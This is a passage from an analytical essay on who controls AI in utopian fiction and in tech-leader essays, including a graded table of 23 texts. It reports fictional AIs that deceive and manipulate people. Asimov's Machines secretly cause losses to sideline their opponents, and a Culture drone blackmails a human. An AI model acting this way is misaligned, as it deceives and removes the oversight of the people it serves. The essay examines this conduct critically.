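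Workers have much less control than consumers. Citizens serve in the industrial army from 21 to 45, and during that time they cannot vote for the president or the heads of their own trades. Leete thinks such votes would ruin discipline. Retired members of each trade elect its leaders, and men outside the army elect the president. Women serve in a separate army. According to a later chapter of *Looking Backward*, retired women choose its general, who sits in the president's cabinet and can veto measures on women's work.

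Workers also cannot resign and look for a better employer. Leete calls service a matter of course rather than compulsion, but adds that a man who escaped it would have "no possible way to provide for his existence". In Bellamy's twelfth chapter, an able man who persistently refuses to work is punished with solitary imprisonment on bread and water.

West suspects that politicians with this much power would abuse it. Leete replies that human nature hasn't changed but motives have. He says no official can enrich himself or anyone else by misusing his position, and since everyone has the same income, nobody needs a bribe or can afford to offer one. Like Andreessen, Leete relies on incentives instead of good character.

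Bellamy's argument works fairly well for money but poorly for power. An official with nothing to buy might still want to keep his rank, promote his friends or punish a critic. The administration both assigns a critic's work and provides his living. Under the removal test, the good outcome fails if officials stop respecting the rules. Bellamy makes the domestic half of the cooperative-government assumption and argues for it at length.

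William Morris, the English designer and socialist, was appalled by how bureaucratic and machine-like the society in Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* was, according to an Aberystwyth University page on machines in fiction. He replied with his own utopia, *News from Nowhere* (1890), where machines do only the work that people would find irksome by hand. In *The Story of Utopias*, Lewis Mumford asks who employs the worker, who owns the tools and who organises production in Icaria, an earlier French utopia. The answer is the state every time, and Mumford writes that the public is the sole owner only "in theory". Citizens of Icaria and of Bellamy's Boston own an equal share of everything but decide very little at work.

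Bellamy's novel had sold at most 10,000 copies by the end of 1888, but sales later passed half a million, and a Nationalist movement formed to carry out his ideas. Few positive visions have come closer to becoming a sociotechnical imaginary, since other people adopted this one and worked to make it real.

### Shares in an automated Australia

In Brain's novella, the monopolies stay in private hands. Manna is a computer program that manages fast-food workers by giving them instructions through a headset. After it works at one burger chain, shops, hospitals and airports adopt it too. Robots later take over the jobs. The owners of the machines gain control of the country without a coup, because each employer buys a system that saves money.

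The narrator, Jacob, loses his school administration job to software. Robots escort him to Terrafoam, a complex of windowless brown dormitories that each hold 76,800 unemployed people, a number the government is doubling with bunk beds. The rich control the army, the robot police and which candidates appear on the ballot. Microphones, cameras and phone taps let the state jail anyone who discusses a protest. Jacob's roommate Burt expects nothing from the rich, who "have no need for us anymore", so Brain rejects the assumption that they will share their wealth voluntarily.

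Two visitors offer Jacob a way out. Years earlier Eric Renson, an American from the open-source software movement, had founded a company called 4GC to build a society where robots make everything and everyone has an equal share. Brain gives the terms of the sale:

- 4GC sold one billion shares at $1,000 each, which raised $1 trillion.
- Each person can use only one share. Jacob's father bought him two, so he gives the other to Burt.
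- Renson bought 1.5 million square miles of the Australian outback for $250 billion. One of the visitors, Linda, says he secured everything a billion people needed to be self-sufficient for about $600 billion.
- Every resident receives 1,000 credits a week to spend, and nobody has to work.

The land comes to slightly less than an acre per shareholder, at about $260 an acre. After construction began, Australia's citizens chose to merge with the project, which roughly doubled the project's land.

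A share is cheap for lifelong security, but not for the billions of people who, Burt recalls, lived on a dollar or two a day at the turn of the century. One share would have cost them 500 to 1,000 days' income. Renson believed that everyone should have an equal share, but he sold a billion shares in a world of more than six billion people. The others depend on somebody buying a share for them, and Jacob escapes only because his father did.

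Early buyers also had to trust Renson, because they were paying for a society that did not exist yet and he could have kept the money or changed the terms. Brain mentions rules against abuse of the shares but doesn't say whether shareholders could dismiss the founder. He states the benevolent-developer assumption without arguing for it. Under the removal test, if Renson had been dishonest, a billion people would have lost $1,000 each and still lived under their old governments.

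Those governments are remarkably cooperative. Australia sells a large part of its territory and then joins the buyer. The American authorities let residents of Terrafoam leave, and Cynthia, the other visitor, says they do so out of self-interest, because each departure means one less mouth to feed. But Brain doesn't explain why America's rulers, who have a robot army and are used to owning everything, tolerate a rich society that recruits on their territory and shows their citizens what they are missing.

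Inside the project, machines enforce the rules. Residents agree to nine principles that Renson wrote, including "Nothing is anonymous" and "Obey the rules". Most have a spinal computer called Vertebrane, which connects their nerves to the network and records everything they sense and do. Robot referees monitor this feed. If a man runs at somebody with a raised bat, a referee can disconnect his brain from his muscles and take control of his body.

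Linda insists this is nothing like Manna because "you are always in control". That is true when she orders clothes or watches a film, but not when a referee thinks she is about to break a rule. She also says the residents make the rules together, and Brain includes government and voting among the subjects newcomers study. Residents have real power if they can change any rule, including those that govern the referees, but less if Renson's nine principles, which newcomers must accept before entering, are permanent.

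Jacob asks what would stop somebody from seizing the system and turning everyone into "an army of zombies". Linda answers that the machines learn consciously instead of running programs, and have a stricter moral code than most people, so they would reject a harmful instruction. The final restraint is therefore the machines' own character, as in Brautigan's poem. Her argument is weaker now than it may have seemed in 2003, because today's AI models also acquire their behaviour by learning, and users still find ways around their safeguards.

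Brain's argument is strongest where it contrasts the two societies. With similar robots, Australians get a permanent holiday and Americans get a bunk in a brown cube, which matches Cave and Dihal's pairing of ease with obsolescence. Ownership accounts for most of this difference, but it explains less about surveillance, since the referees see more of Linda's life than the American police saw of Jacob's.

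### Why power stays dispersed in the Culture

Banks's Culture is a civilisation of about 30 trillion people spread across the galaxy, with no money and no laws. Its most capable members are Minds, AIs that run starships and huge artificial habitats. Jude Roberts, who interviewed Banks in 2010, calls the novels both a political platform and an ethical playground, and records that Banks had been imagining the Culture since at least the 1970s. Banks defends its politics directly in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), an essay that Ken MacLeod, a fellow novelist, posted online for him that August. He writes that the Culture doesn't really exist, but argues seriously that something like it could.

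The Culture began about 9,000 years before the stories, when ships and space habitats broke away from the states and companies that had built them. They developed AI at about the same time, and humans and machines worked together to survive. Since then, AIs have designed nearly all the new AIs. The Minds therefore seem to have gained control gradually as they took over more of the work, without conquest or a formal transfer of power. Banks calls the full story of the Culture's formation "untold" and says it was more troubled than the Culture's later manner suggests.

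He gives several reasons why nobody has since gained power over the whole society. The first is that ships and habitats in space are nearly self-sufficient and can move away, whereas a rebel town on a planet can be surrounded by an army. A government could destroy the ships and habitats, but it would then lose whatever they contributed.

Banks also thinks repression creates opponents. If a state finds 100 rebels and kills them all, he writes, it will have 200 or 300 by the end of the day. He accepts that governments may have crushed many attempts to break away, but argues that rebels need to succeed only once.

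If each uprising has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% after 20 uprisings and 92% after 50. But this assumes that a failed uprising doesn't make the next one harder. If the government learns enough from each uprising to halve the next one's chance, the chance that any succeeds stays below 10% however often people rebel. In Brain's America, the state jails people before they can organise, and no uprising starts. Whether repression leads to more rebellion may depend on how much the government can see and how many human soldiers it needs.

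Conditions on board are another reason. People who live surrounded by vacuum depend on one another and on their machines, so Banks expects them to share within each habitat while the habitats leave one another alone. He calls this "socialism within, anarchy without" and says it will happen whatever kind of society the settlers come from. The philosopher Joseph Heath opens his essay on the novels, *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), with a similar idea. A friend introduces the Culture by describing the street dogs of Thailand, where the descendants of any breed soon revert to one common type. Human crews might not converge so reliably, and mutual dependence could also strengthen a captain who controls the air supply.

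Each of the largest ships carries all of the Culture's knowledge and can do anything the Culture can do, so there is no capital for an enemy or an ambitious citizen to capture. Because goods are plentiful, people lose most of their motive to steal, and those who want to rule usually end up playing elaborate games in virtual reality. Banks adds that one of the few rules the Culture follows strictly is that the more people want power, the less they should have.

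The last reason is the character of the machines. Their designers make them want to live, to experience things and to understand. Banks thinks such a machine would find a uniform universe boring, because nothing in it would be unknown. But a curious Mind might not be kind, and could keep its humans as an experiment. Banks also concedes that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with people, but then assumes they would cooperate, perhaps because their software could be designed to do so.

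### What a citizen of the Culture can and cannot do

Citizens have considerable freedom under the Minds.

| Action | What a citizen can do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Anyone can call a ballot on any issue, and everyone it affects has one vote, whether human or machine | A machine usually carries out the result, and starships allow a narrower range of votes |
| Refuse | Nothing is compulsory | Others may stop inviting a rude person to parties, and a drone follows a murderer for life |
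| Leave | A person, a ship or a whole habitat can go | Someone who leaves for another civilisation loses the Culture's technology |
| Overrule a Mind by force | No practical means | A Mind runs its ship without human help |

The right to leave is the strongest of these. Before a war with the Idirans, a religious empire, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral, and many of its members never rejoined. A government that lets dissenters leave with their homes and weapons can't easily force a policy on them.

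An individual has less protection than a habitat. A passenger who dislikes her ship's Mind needs another ship to leave, and another Mind will be running that one. Because ships are hard to besiege, a bad Mind is also hard to remove. Banks jokes that humans on starships have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen to their guests.

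Voting is even weaker under the removal test. If the Minds stopped caring about humans, citizens could still hold a ballot, but they would rely on the Minds to carry it out. The good outcome therefore depends on benevolent machines, an assumption Banks argues for, and not on generous owners. He describes no owners, and the manufacturing machines aren't conscious enough for anyone to exploit.

Critics have questioned whether citizens really govern themselves. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Minds as governing the worlds where people live, and finds "dark places and puzzles" in this liberal utopia. In a lecture at Cambridge, Dihal argues more generally that imagined machines need humanlike qualities to fulfil people's hopes, and that those qualities also leave them free to choose not to. By this reasoning, a Mind wise enough to look after billions of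 people could also decide to stop.

Banks put similar criticisms into his novels. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the main character, Horza, fights for the Idirans because he thinks the Culture has handed its future to machines. *The Player of Games* (1988), which Amodei cites as evidence that fairness wins, is less reassuring about the right to refuse. A drone tempts Gurgeh, a bored champion of board games, into cheating and then blackmails him. As a result, he volunteers for a mission to a cruel empire. At the end, the reader learns that the drone was working for the Culture's secret service, and that machines far cleverer than Gurgeh had arranged for him to agree to go, though nobody forced him.

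In *Excession* (1996), Banks shows Minds restraining one another. Several conspire to draw the Culture into a war with a brutal species called the Affront, and other Minds uncover the plot. A ship's Mind reads people's thoughts without permission, and the others despise it and give it an obscene nickname, but they don't stop it. Rivalry and disapproval among equals restrain the Minds, as they do states, but the humans can do little except hope that the better Minds win.

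### Power that nobody sees

Citizens of the Culture know who runs their habitats, but most people in Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) don't know who runs their economy. Four computers called the Machines advise the managers of the world economy. The world's chief official, Stephen Byerley, notices small errors, such as a steel surplus and a canal that is behind schedule. He suspects that an anti-Machine group is trying to discredit the computers by ignoring their instructions.

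Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, works out that the Machines already allow for disobedience. They deliberately cause minor losses so that their opponents lose influential jobs while everyone else suffers as little as possible. The Machines are forbidden to harm humanity or, through inaction, let it come to harm, and they have concluded that humanity would be worse off without them. Byerley objects that people have then lost any say in their own future. Calvin replies that they never had a say, because economic forces they didn't understand had always decided their future.

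Her reply leaves out that the Machines, unlike a recession, choose their victims and plan against the people who try to stop them. People couldn't vote against a Machine policy they disliked, because they wouldn't know it existed. Asimov does address the question of control. He gives the Machines good intentions, has his characters argue about whether that is enough, and leaves readers to decide whether to be relieved or alarmed.

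Power can also go unseen in a society without rulers. In Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974), anarchists have lived for generations on Anarres, a poor, dry moon with no government, police or private property. Computers suggest where people should work, and anyone may refuse. Yet the physicist Shevek can publish his theories only with the help of a senior colleague, Sabul, who demands to be named as co-author. A playwright who mocks the society meets such hostility that he breaks down, and because nobody ordered this punishment, he cannot appeal against it.

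The Culture also uses disapproval instead of law. Banks makes this sound mild, with people not being invited to parties or being mocked in anonymous articles. Le Guin shows how the same method can silence a person whose work depends on his neighbours' approval. A shunned citizen of the Culture can move to another habitat and live just as well, whereas Le Guin's Anarres is too poor to offer its people many alternatives. Shevek and his friends set up their own press in response, and he travels to the rich planet that his ancestors left. In Le Guin's novel, informal power is limited only as long as people are willing to keep defying it.

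### Assuming good control and overlooking control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about losing control of AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), deliberately avoids all of these questions in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He asks readers to suppose that humanity has developed superintelligence safely, governs it well and makes good use of the wealth it brings. He calls the result a "solved world" and asks what people would live for if machines did everything useful better than humans could.

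Bostrom stipulates that the technology is well controlled, and his conclusions depend on that condition. An author who promises a good outcome without noticing that somebody would have to run the machines well has overlooked control. The two approaches can look alike because neither explains how control would work, but Bostrom makes clear that he is assuming it. Someone who doubts that governments will manage superintelligence well can still learn from his discussion of boredom and purpose, because he never claims that they will.

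The grades used for the other texts don't quite fit Bostrom's stipulation. "Needed but unsaid" is wrong because he says it. "Stated without argument" is closer, but it usually describes a claim the author wants readers to believe, such as Zuckerberg's promise that Meta will bring superintelligence to everyone. Bostrom only asks what would follow if his assumption were true. The Future of Life Institute's contest falls in between, because the institute told entrants to assume a peaceful 2045 but also hoped to find policies in their stories that might work in the real world.

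Stipulating a condition causes trouble when somebody later drops it. A philosopher can reasonably explore the claim "If good institutions control superintelligence, people will need new sources of purpose." Without the condition, the claim becomes a forecast, and a government that believed it might pay for leisure programmes before deciding who would control the machines or provide people's incomes. Restoring the condition is a simple way to check whether a conclusion still holds.

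It may also be impossible to set aside completely the question of who is in control. People find purpose in governing themselves, as Shevek does when he helps to start a press and argues with his neighbours about the future of Anarres. In Bostrom's solved world, the large political questions have already been settled, and how life there feels would depend on who settled them. Politics could occupy citizens for centuries if they still made the decisions, but if a wise machine made them, citizens would have lost an activity that might have given them something to live for.

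## How often each assumption appears

Bostrom says he is assuming good control. Few of the other authors are so explicit, which makes their assumptions harder to count. The table below grades 23 texts from the earlier sections. They are not a random sample, so the fractions describe only these texts. The table omits Bostrom, whose stipulation fits none of the grades, and the scenario exercises written to test plans. Amodei's June 2026 essay is more a policy proposal than a vision, but the table includes it for comparison with what he wrote in 2024.

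"Unsaid" is short for "needed but unsaid", and "No" means that the author rejects the assumption or doesn't need it. "Gap" means that a promise needs some kind of support, but the author leaves open which kind. For example, a tax, a purchase or a gift could fill OpenAI's public wealth fund. Cooperation between governments and lawful conduct at home are parts of the same assumption, so the grade reflects whichever the author supports more openly.

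The rows run from AI developers through other technologists, foresight exercises and governments to fiction.

| Text | Named controller | Benevolent developer | Cooperative governments | Voluntary redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021) | None | No | No | No |
| Altman, "The Intelligence Age" (2024) | None | Gap | No | Gap |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | A coalition of democracies | Stated | Argued | Stated |
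| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) | None | Stated | No | Gap |
| Zuckerberg, *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) | Meta | Stated | No | No |
| Suleyman, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) | Microsoft | Stated | Stated | No |
| OpenAI, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" (2026) | None | No | No | Gap |
| Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) | Companies, with a government veto on releases | No | Argued | No |
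| Zuckerberg, *The Future is for Everyone* (2026) | Many holders in balance, including Meta | No | No | No |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Competing companies | No | Stated | No |
| Buterin, *d/acc* (2025) | Individual users, as far as possible | No | Stated | Argued |
| World Economic Forum, "Positive AI Economic Futures" (2021) | None | No | Stated | No |
| Yass, "To Light" (2022) | A global alliance, then humanity | No | Argued | Gap |
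| Wagner and colleagues, "Peace Through Prophecy" (2022) | A central project under a treaty | No | Argued | No |
| African Union strategy (2024) | Companies outside Africa | No | Stated | Stated |
| UK action plan (2025) | Mostly foreign companies | No | Stated | No |
| US action plan (2025) | American companies | Stated | Argued | Gap |
| China's global action plan (2025) | None | No | Stated | Stated |
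| China's AI Plus (2025) | The Communist Party | No | Unsaid | No |
| Bellamy, *Looking Backward* (1888) | The nation, through its president | No | Argued | No |
| Brautigan, "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" (1967) | The machines | No | No | Unsaid |
| Banks, *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) | The Minds | No | No | No |
| Brain, *Manna* (2003) | Machines that follow the founder's rules | Stated | Stated | No |

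Six of the 23 texts name no controller, and four of those six come from Altman or OpenAI. Amodei's 2024 essay is the only text that relies on all three assumptions.

### The counts

| Assumption | Argued or stated | With "unsaid" added | With gaps added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent developer | 6 (26%) | 6 (26%) | 7 (30%) |
| Cooperative governments | 14 (61%) | 15 (65%) | 15 (65%) |
| Voluntary redistribution | 4 (17%) | 5 (22%) | 10 (43%) |

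Adding "needed but unsaid" changes each count by one text at most, because few texts meet that grade's strict conditions. But a suspicious reader who took every gap as hidden reliance on generosity would find voluntary redistribution in ten texts instead of five. Any claim that these authors usually expect the rich to share therefore depends mostly on how the reader interprets five unclear promises.

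Cooperative governments are the most common assumption under every count. Authors also defend this assumption most often, with six of the 14 giving a reason why governments would behave well. Only Buterin defends the assumption of voluntary redistribution. None of the six authors who rely on a benevolent developer explains why the company would mean well.

Some grades are disputable, and changing one would move a count by about four percentage points. The American plan gets "Argued" because the White House gives allies reasons to cooperate, but a reader who considered only the jobs and medicines the plan promises Americans would grade it "No". OpenAI's 2026 paper gets "No" for the assumption of a benevolent developer because it recommends audits and incident reports. Nemitz considers its proposals largely non-binding, and a reader who agrees with him might conclude that the paper still relies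 on the company's goodwill.

An author with three "No" grades can still be trusting somebody or something else. Altman's 2021 plan needs a legislature that will pass a large tax and keep it, which cooperative government as defined here doesn't cover. Banks relies on the good character of the Minds instead of a company's.

### Whom each kind of author trusts

| Kind of text | Number | Benevolent developer | Cooperative governments | Voluntary redistribution |
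|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1, plus 3 gaps |
| Other technologists | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Foresight exercises | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0, plus 1 gap |
| Governments | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2, plus 1 gap |
| Fiction | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These counts include assumptions marked "unsaid". Authors tend to trust the kind of institution they speak for. Four of the nine texts from AI developers rely on a well-meaning developer, compared with two of the other 14. All five government strategies rely on governments.

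Some of this pattern reflects what the writers had to cover. A ministry has to plan for dealings with other states, whatever it thinks of them. The figure for foresight exercises is partly due to the Future of Life Institute's rules, which required entrants to describe a world without a major war. The developers have less excuse, because nothing required them to leave out courts, regulators or rivals that might restrain a company.

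### Company texts before and after 2025

All three company texts from 2026 name the control problem, meaning they warn about who might hold the most capable AI and propose some limit. OpenAI warns against control by a few, Zuckerberg wants a balance of power, and Amodei wants checks on companies and governments. Of the three texts from 2021 to 2024, only Amodei's clearly names the problem. Altman's 2024 warning that scarce AI would become a tool for the rich is about access rather than control.

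The earlier share of one in three could easily change because it comes from only three texts, and other company texts from the period weaken the contrast. Suleyman published "Containment for AI" in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2024, and Altman published the opinion piece "Who will control the future of AI?" in the *Washington Post* that July. Adding both would raise the earlier share to three in five. Company leaders were already writing about control in 2024, though not always in the essays where they described a good future.

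Reliance on a benevolent developer changed more sharply. One of the three company texts from 2021 to 2024 relies on one, as do all three from 2025, but none from 2026 does. Amodei and Zuckerberg each stated the assumption in one essay and rejected it in a later one, which is better evidence of the change than these fractions.

Some of what Amodei left out in 2024 may reflect his judgement of what was politically possible rather than his beliefs about companies. In June 2026 he wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on modest measures such as transparency laws because these "felt like all that was possible".

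### Coding faith in technology

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied a related question more formally: how far technology leaders place excessive trust in technology as the answer to complex social problems. He calls this belief system the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine. He began with 19 people who run or finance leading AI companies and found 32 eligible texts. He then kept two texts by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Suleyman, Sundar Pichai of Google, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

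He scored each of the 14 texts in four steps:

1. He labelled individual sentences. Twelve codes mark parts of the doctrine, such as a utopian future or technology as the driver of progress, and each has an opposite for sentences that contradict it. Ten more codes mark ways of responding to a concern about AI.
2. He converted the number of sentences under each code into a rate per 1,000 words, so that long texts would not score higher merely for being long.
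3. He gave the codes he considered central or forceful a weight of two, and the others a weight of one.
4. He added up the points for the doctrine and the points against it.

Those totals give two scores. Adherence is the points for the doctrine minus the points against it. Balance is the smaller total divided by the sum of both, so it runs from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly split one. In his example, a text with ten points for the doctrine and five against has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. A text with two points for and one against would have the same balance but an adherence of 1.

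Ten of the 14 texts combine a utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress. In 13, the author admits a risk and then turns back towards technology, for example by proposing a technical remedy or playing down the concern. The exception is Andreessen's manifesto, in which he admits no risks.

The scoring rules affect how critical a text appears. Admitting a risk counts as one point against the doctrine and proposing a technical remedy counts as two points for it, so a text that admits one risk and offers one good remedy ends up a point closer to the doctrine. Rebutting a worry about AI also counts as one point for the doctrine, even when the worry is mistaken.

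The figure of 13 also doesn't show how many authors are uncritical. It includes Amodei's remarks at a 2023 safety summit, which Pérez-Urbina found to be strongly against the doctrine overall, so careful authors can make the turn back to technology too.

Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text, and Pérez-Urbina links a general rise in the doctrine to the period after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. He notes, for instance, that four of the five texts with the most quasi-religious confidence in technology date from that period, but so do ten of all 14 texts, so a random five would include between three and four on average. The evidence is stronger for his finding that opinions moved further apart. The six texts he singles out as most extreme, four for the doctrine and two against, all appeared after the launch, which would happen only about 7% of the time if six texts were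 drawn at random.

With two texts per author, a change may also reflect the occasion for which each text was written. Amodei's earlier text was a speech about a safety policy and his later one was an essay on the benefits of AI, so his score was almost certain to rise. Pérez-Urbina warns against treating such differences as changes of conviction. He doesn't report using a second coder, so we don't know how often another reader would have labelled the same sentences differently.

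Pérez-Urbina's codes don't record who owns or controls AI. He counts a promise that everyone will be rich as a utopian future whether the money comes from a tax or from a billionaire's generosity. Three of his texts also appear in the table of 23, and they show that his scores reveal little about control. Andreessen's manifesto scores among the most extreme for the doctrine, yet it rejects both the benevolent developer and voluntary redistribution. Altman's "The Intelligence Age" also scores very high, but leaves only gaps. *Machines of Loving Grace*, the one text that makes all three assumptions, is classed as "Benign Techno-Optimism", which means hope tempered by serious counterarguments.

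### Is the company indispensable?

Barkett (February 2026) read that essay much less charitably. He compared it with "The Intelligence Age" and found four rhetorical moves in both:

- **Self-exemption.** The author distances himself from grand prophecy, then makes grand predictions.
- **Inevitability.** AI appears as the next stage of history. Altman's phrase "deep learning worked", for example, leaves out the people who chose to fund it and the rival methods they passed over.
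- **Qualified acknowledgement.** The author admits a risk, but his optimistic conclusion stays the same.
- **Implicit indispensability.** The good future seems to need the author's company, though he never presents it as a business with competitors and investors.

Barkett argues that the leaders of two competing firms with different cultures would probably not have written such similar essays by choice alone. He thinks their shared position, as private developers of a technology with enormous stakes and few established rules, pushes them towards the same kind of argument. He allows that imitation and market pressure may explain part of the similarity.

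Amodei's 2024 statement that it is dangerous to view companies as "unilaterally shaping the world" seems to count against the claim about indispensability. Barkett quotes the word "dangerous" as part of Amodei's self-exemption but doesn't discuss the warning about companies. His test for disclaimers is still a fair way to judge it. He writes that a disclaimer matters if it narrows the claims that follow, introduces real alternatives or survives the rest of the essay.

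Amodei's warning passes that test fairly well, since his coalition of democracies is a real alternative to control by companies. Barkett describes the state in this plan as mainly an instrument that AI firms should align with their own interests, but that is hard to reconcile with a coalition that controls the technology. The plan does require a cooperative AI industry, though any of several companies could play Anthropic's role.

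Barkett's finding fits Altman's "The Intelligence Age" better. The essay names no government or public body that would control AI, and it uses "we" sometimes for humanity and sometimes for the people building the technology. A reader could easily conclude that progress depends on letting those people continue.

The finding is also difficult to disprove, because on Barkett's reading a chief executive may be promoting his company even when he hardly mentions it. Barkett does not say what a chief executive could write that would count as evidence against indispensability. Zuckerberg openly promotes Meta in his 2025 essay, which suggests that silence about the company isn't a fixed feature of the genre.

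By 2026 Amodei was less reticent as well. In his June essay he announces that Anthropic has written a legislative proposal on testing AI models and a policy framework on job losses, and will back them with substantial money. This is closer to Barkett's request that companies appear openly as interested parties, but it also lets critics make his complaint more directly. The New Republic describes a chief executive setting out how he would like companies like his own to be regulated, just as Anthropic prepared to go public. A company that helps to write the rules has some influence over AI even if the government enforces them.

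### What close reading can establish

Both scholars use discourse analysis, the study of how people use language to present the world and their own place in it. Their disagreement over *Machines of Loving Grace* shows how much the method's results depend on the reader. Pérez-Urbina credits Amodei with remedies that don't depend on technology, while Barkett thinks the essay's concessions don't matter. Their views are a little closer than this suggests, because Pérez-Urbina suspects that even benign optimism may protect the industry from stricter outside control.

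Neither Barkett nor Pérez-Urbina studied readers. Barkett presents the two essays as attempts to shape a shared vision, and says only evidence of how readers received them could show whether they succeeded. Pérez-Urbina suggests surveys and experiments. Researchers could, for example, give people "The Intelligence Age" and ask who they think would run the AI it describes. If most answered "the government", the essay would not be persuading them that OpenAI is indispensable.

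Neither scholar measured the three assumptions directly. The closest published work, *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025), examines unstated assumptions in 31 texts, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. The researchers chose 13 texts by enthusiasts, ten by people who fear catastrophe, five by critics of both groups and three that present several views. They sorted the assumptions into those about human nature, agency, economics and time.

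Several of their results concern who controls AI and who benefits from it. Writers who say that AI will help or endanger "humanity" make it harder to see that some groups will gain or lose more than others. Writers who describe AI as acting by itself draw attention away from the people who build it and decide where to use it. If software wrongly rejects a job applicant, for example, its programmers and the employer who chose it have power over her.

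Garibay-Petersen and colleagues thought that predictions of rapid progress were overstated, and they cited a disputed 2024 demonstration of an AI programmer. Later developments have weakened that part of their argument. By June 2026, Amodei was reporting that AI models wrote most of the code at major AI companies. But their political argument doesn't depend on slow progress, because who directs AI matters even more if the systems are very capable.

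Their study doesn't count how often each assumption occurs or record who controls AI in each text. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) touches on distribution by asking who the "winners" and "losers" are in an organisation's vision of the future, but an author can name the winners without saying who decided that they would win.

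## How the assumptions shape the policies recommended

An author who trusts somebody with AI has little reason to propose limits on them. A chief executive who expects his company to behave well may suggest that it publish its safety tests, but he is unlikely to suggest that it give up some of what it owns. Assumptions about control therefore matter most when an author moves from describing a good future to recommending how to reach it.

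*The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, examines how stories about AI narrow the choice of policies. It compares Andreessen's manifesto with two others, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). MIRI warns that misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity. DAIR wants marginalised communities to help decide what researchers build.

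MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all present the future as nearly fixed unless readers adopt a particular remedy. MIRI wants a global "off switch" for AI development, which would need a strong central authority. Andreessen wants free markets and treats regulation as an obstacle. DAIR wants pressure from below, including the right to refuse a harmful system. A reader who accepts one of these stories has little reason to consider the other remedies, or more modest ones such as a complaints procedure for people harmed by AI.

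Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer the modest remedies. They want governments to record harms, test rules in small pilots and revise them as evidence comes in. To show that regulators can learn from disasters, they cite the nuclear rules that were tightened after Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but they acknowledge that an AI takeover might allow no second chance. Their approach therefore suits everyday harms better than loss of control. They also analysed only one text per group and did not trace how these ideas reach policymakers, so their study is better evidence of what the writers leave out than of why governments leave out the same things.

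### From trust in a developer to transparency

Four of the developers' essays rely on the developer being benevolent: Amodei's from 2024, and Altman's, Zuckerberg's and Suleyman's from 2025. The restraints they propose are mostly ones a company would impose on itself. For example, Suleyman would restrict what Microsoft's systems may do on their own, and Zuckerberg would be careful about which models Meta releases. Outside the essays, Anthropic campaigned mainly for transparency laws until June 2026. None of the four authors proposes a limit on ownership, such as barring companies from buying rivals, or barring those that build the largest models from owning the largest datacenters.

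Disclosure makes sense as a policy if the company controlling the technology means well, because it helps the company find its mistakes and lets outsiders confirm its good intentions. It is much less useful against a company that intends to do something the public would oppose, because someone else must then have the power to stop the company.

O'Sullivan is less charitable in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe while building the technology make themselves look like humanity's indispensable guardians, which helps them deflect democratic oversight. His best evidence is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. The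 board's most important power failed as an internal restraint. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

O'Sullivan's claim about motives is harder to establish, and warnings don't always protect the companies that issue them. In 2026, for example, Amodei used his warnings to argue for mandatory tests.

Some texts don't fit the pattern. In *Manna*, Brain trusts the founder completely, yet his main proposal is to give each resident one equal share of ownership. Andreessen doesn't count on developers' kindness, but he still opposes limits on them because he trusts competition.

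It is also unclear how much the assumption causes the recommendation. Amodei's proposals became much stricter when he stopped relying on developers' goodwill. Zuckerberg rejected the same assumption two months later, but the balance of power he proposes still leaves Meta free to choose what it owns and which models it releases. A company's interests could explain both what its leader assumes and what he recommends.

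### From trust in governments to chips and coalitions

Authors who trust their own government tend to recommend policies that restrain other governments, because their main concern is whether their own stays ahead. In 2024 Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to deny chips to its adversaries, and the White House made similar plans in 2025. Neither plan set firm limits on how American agencies could use AI against Americans.

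Export controls also increase the power of the government that applies them, because officials who decide which foreign customers may buy chips have some influence over the domestic companies that want to sell them.

This pattern has several exceptions, in which authors rely on governments to cooperate but also try to limit what they do with the result. In June 2026, Amodei kept the coalition but added limits on its members. Buterin's emergency plan for stopping AI chips would not let any government exempt its own army. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* calls for more cooperation than either, proposing a single international project with a monopoly on developing AGI. It also says the project should make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Its preferred model is Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium that built a satellite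 network and gave member countries votes based on their investment and use.

### From trust in sharing to training and pledges

China's global action plan and the African Union's strategy both rely on richer countries or companies to share voluntarily, and recommend training, infrastructure and technical help. Amodei relied partly on philanthropy in 2024. These policies give people skills and services but no claim on AI profits. A nurse in Accra who takes a free course on diagnostic software learns something useful but receives nothing extra if the software's maker becomes very rich.

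This is the weakest of the three patterns, because nearly everyone recommends access and training. China's AI Plus promises retraining that doesn't depend on anyone's generosity, and Zuckerberg promises every person an assistant but not an income. Training is cheap compared with a dividend and takes nothing from the owners of AI, which may be enough to explain its popularity.

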